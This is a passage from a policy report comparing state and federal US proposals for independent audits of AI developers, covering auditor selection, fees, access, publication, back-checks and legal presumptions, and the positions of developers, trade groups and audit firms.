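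AB 1405 treats licensed accountants differently. If they follow their profession's standards, it deems them to satisfy its rules on independence, competence and what a report must contain. The state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Relying on the profession's standards is sensible for conflicts of interest, because accountants already have detailed rules on them. It is less reassuring for technical skill, because although the accountants' own code also demands competence, an accountancy licence is little evidence that someone can test an AI model.

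SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and freedom from the client's control. Applicants propose their own metrics and methods. An IVO can charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. Every year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it doesn't have to report its findings.

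The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology well, but their employers may later hire the organisations whose criteria the engineers helped to write.

It is unclear how much work the registered auditors will have. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a 1 July hearing, found that no California law yet required independent AI audits. Earlier versions of the state's 2025 frontier AI law and a companion chatbot law had included an audit requirement, but lawmakers removed it from both. Two more chatbot bills with audit requirements were moving through the legislature at the time.

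Illinois will require audits a year before California has to open its register, and California's rules cover audits of compliance with its own laws. The first auditors to work under the Illinois Act may therefore not be on any state's register.

### Virginia: a study of licensing

Virginia's HB 797 began as a plan to license IVOs through the state's information technology agency, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The legislature turned it into a study. The governor approved the bill on 8 April 2026, and it took effect on 1 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

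The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate whether a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs) is feasible and what effect it would have. IVOs would assess whether AI systems follow best practices for preventing injury and property damage. The commission must examine existing standards for reducing AI risks, current ways of measuring whether they work, what other states do, and the cost. The state budgeted $25,000 for the study, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which is enough to collect existing evidence but hardly to run trial audits.

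HB 797 doesn't require an audit or set out what one must cover. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that legislators will consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the feasibility study goes as intended. The study could instead find that licensing isn't worth the cost.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration announced it together with an executive order, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

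The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed on dates in early December with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company has promised:

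| What each company promised | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Take on an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say which technical safety controls it plans to build, and when | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum in-house standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping its promises | 31 January 2027 |

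The promises have dates but aren't binding, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The list of commitments also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor will examine or whether anyone will publish the results. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December with a consulting firm that has never tested an AI model. It is also unclear whether existing reviewers count. METR already has staff inside Anthropic, but it takes no fee, so Anthropic may not count as having hired it.

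The order of the deadlines could cause problems too. The companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to finish their internal standards. An auditor could use that month to point out weaknesses in the drafts, but would then be partly auditing its own advice.

The pledge is still useful because it applies two years before California must have its register and a year before Illinois requires an audit. Reporters can also ask each company in January whom it hired and what access the auditor has. A company that refused to answer would break no law, but it would look bad after promising publicly.

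### The federal draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text released for comment before a formal bill. It was still a draft when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it for the July hearing.

The draft would create a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to license IVOs. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year to verify that they complied with the Act and to assess whether their framework, policies and risk controls were adequate. This goes further than Illinois. In the biology test example, a federal IVO could object that the threshold of 80 was too high.

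Developers would have to give the IVO prompt access to unredacted materials, staff and records. The Center would review the results, refer problems to the Attorney General and publish summaries of the findings across the industry. It could suspend or revoke an IVO's licence.

This is close to the arrangement for American hospitals. Medicare's regulator has been reluctant to use its powers against accreditors, so the Center's powers might go unused too. The draft would also have the Center evaluate AI systems itself, which is more promising. The Center could back-check an IVO's report against its own findings on the same model, although the committee's summary mentions no duty to do so.

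### The safeguards compared

"Blank" marks a question that the law, the pledge or the committee's summary of the federal draft leaves open. Virginia is left out because its law only requires a study.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord, with December deadlines | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The company, from registered auditors once the register opens | The company | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
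| Who pays | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result | The company; an IVO's fee can't depend on the result | The company hires the auditor; terms blank | Blank |
| Guaranteed access | All materials reasonably necessary, with limits on copying and notes | Blank, but the auditor must report material gaps | Blank | Unredacted materials, staff and records |
| Consulting for the same client | Unclear; "financial interest" has no definition | Possible, but not if it impairs independence, and auditors can't audit their own work | Blank | The Center would set rules on conflicts of interest |
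| What is published | A summary and a redacted report | Details of auditors, but no audit results | Blank | Summaries of findings across the industry |
| Who back-checks the auditor | Blank | Blank; the agency may investigate complaints | Blank | Blank; the Center reviews results |
| What follows a bad finding | The Attorney General may sue over violations, for up to $1 million, then $3 million each | Blank; depends on the law the auditor was checking | Blank | The Center can refer the case to the Attorney General |
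| Legal protection for a pass | None | None automatically; a court can consider the audit | Blank | Blank |

The row on back-checks is the most worrying. The reform that made Gujarat's auditors more honest combined back-checks with random assignment and payment from a central fund. Illinois and California adopted only a weaker safeguard, a ban on fees that depend on the result, so a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

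### The dispute over legal protection

The first version of SB 813 offered companies a strong reason to seek certification. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill would have let California's Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, though the person harmed could have rebutted this with evidence.

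Suppose an AI model gives a factory dangerous instructions and a worker is hurt. The worker normally has to show that the developer was careless. Under the first version of SB 813, if the developer was certified, the worker would also have had to overcome a presumption that it had been careful. The developer would hold most of the evidence needed to do that, such as internal test results.

There is a reasonable case for such a presumption. Certification was voluntary, and a company might not pay for it or open its records without getting something in return. If certifiers were good, the presumption would usually be correct and would spare careful companies some expensive lawsuits. But developers would choose their certifiers, and because a certificate would protect them against lawsuits even if the inspection was poor, they would have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Lawsuits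 are also one of the few ways to discover that a certifier missed something, and the presumption would have made them harder to win.

By January 2026, amendments to the bill had replaced these organisations with IVOs and a new state commission, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The presumption was gone by the July hearing, where the Assembly committee proposed a compromise that became part of the law. Under that compromise, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone audited it under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

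Under this wording, the worker can still argue that the audit was superficial. The wording could even help the worker, because the fact that an audit took place is relevant whatever the auditor found. If the auditor had warned about dangerous instructions and the developer had done nothing, the audit would be good evidence of carelessness.

None of the three states' laws therefore gives a company that passes an audit anything like a hospital's deemed status. The Illinois Act does deem a developer compliant if it tells the state that it will follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent, but only to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. A private auditor's approval is not enough. The federal rules must themselves require independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois, and breaking them counts as breaking the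 Illinois Act.

Even without a formal rule, a favourable audit could protect a company. An Illinois official with a small staff may see little reason to investigate a developer whose auditor reported substantial compliance. A court may also give a lot of weight to a professional's signed report. How much protection an audit provides will depend on the first few cases.

### What the interested groups want

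The large developers have moved towards supporting compulsory audits. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In 2024 Anthropic had favoured developing a testing system gradually, but in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory tests by qualified third parties, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail.

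Anthropic's proposal would give evaluators more than Illinois does, including access to the developer's most capable models and broad freedom to publish criticism. It also suggests government money or a pooled fund, so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. The pooled fund resembles the central fund in the Gujarat trial and would remove the threat of a withheld fee, but developers would still hire their own evaluators.

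Amodei models the regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). This is an odd choice for someone who wants strong outside checks, because the FAA left much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. The FAA's power to ground aircraft is a better example to follow than its practice of delegating certification work to manufacturers.

Trade associations were more hostile. TechNet opposed SB 813 because states were writing different rules, citing a pilot programme in Connecticut and a proposal in Ohio. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a seven-member commission couldn't have the expertise to set standards for every use of AI. The final law answers much of that objection because it replaces the commission with an existing agency advised by working groups. In a letter on AB 1405, the two groups and other trade associations also complained that the market for AI audits was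 "virtually non-existent" and had no agreed standards. They are right about the shortage, but few firms will train auditors if nobody has to hire them, so waiting for a mature profession could delay audits indefinitely.

Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organisations, sponsored SB 813. Under its approach, the state sets or identifies standards and private experts check companies against them. Supporters such as the Alliance for Secure AI argue that experts can update these standards faster than legislators can rewrite a statute. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of the law, but not to leave out back-checks or rules on who chooses the auditor, because those don't go out of date when the models change.

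The Center for Democracy and Technology is more cautious. It thinks outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise than an internal review. But it warns that there is little agreement about which AI risks matter most, and that it is hard to predict how customers will use or misuse a system. An auditor can therefore follow every procedure correctly and still test for the wrong thing.

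Government evaluators would solve the problem of developers choosing and paying their own auditors, since a developer can't replace them with a friendlier firm. The federal draft comes closest, because its Center would evaluate models as well as license private assessors. The main objection is the shortage of qualified people, who can usually earn more at a developer. A government team that rechecked a random sample of private audits would need far fewer staff than one that did every audit. It would still need to be willing to contradict both the auditor and the company, which senior FAA managers often were not.

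Audit firms have a direct commercial interest in these laws. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, supported AB 1405, and its chief executive, Shea Brown, testified for it. Eticas, another audit company, backed SB 813. The Transparency Coalition isn't neutral either, since its staff advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the Californian ones. Lawmakers are right to listen to audit firms, which know better than most people where clients withhold data. But a firm that gains from compulsory audits may be less keen on a government team that repeats its work and publishes what it missed.
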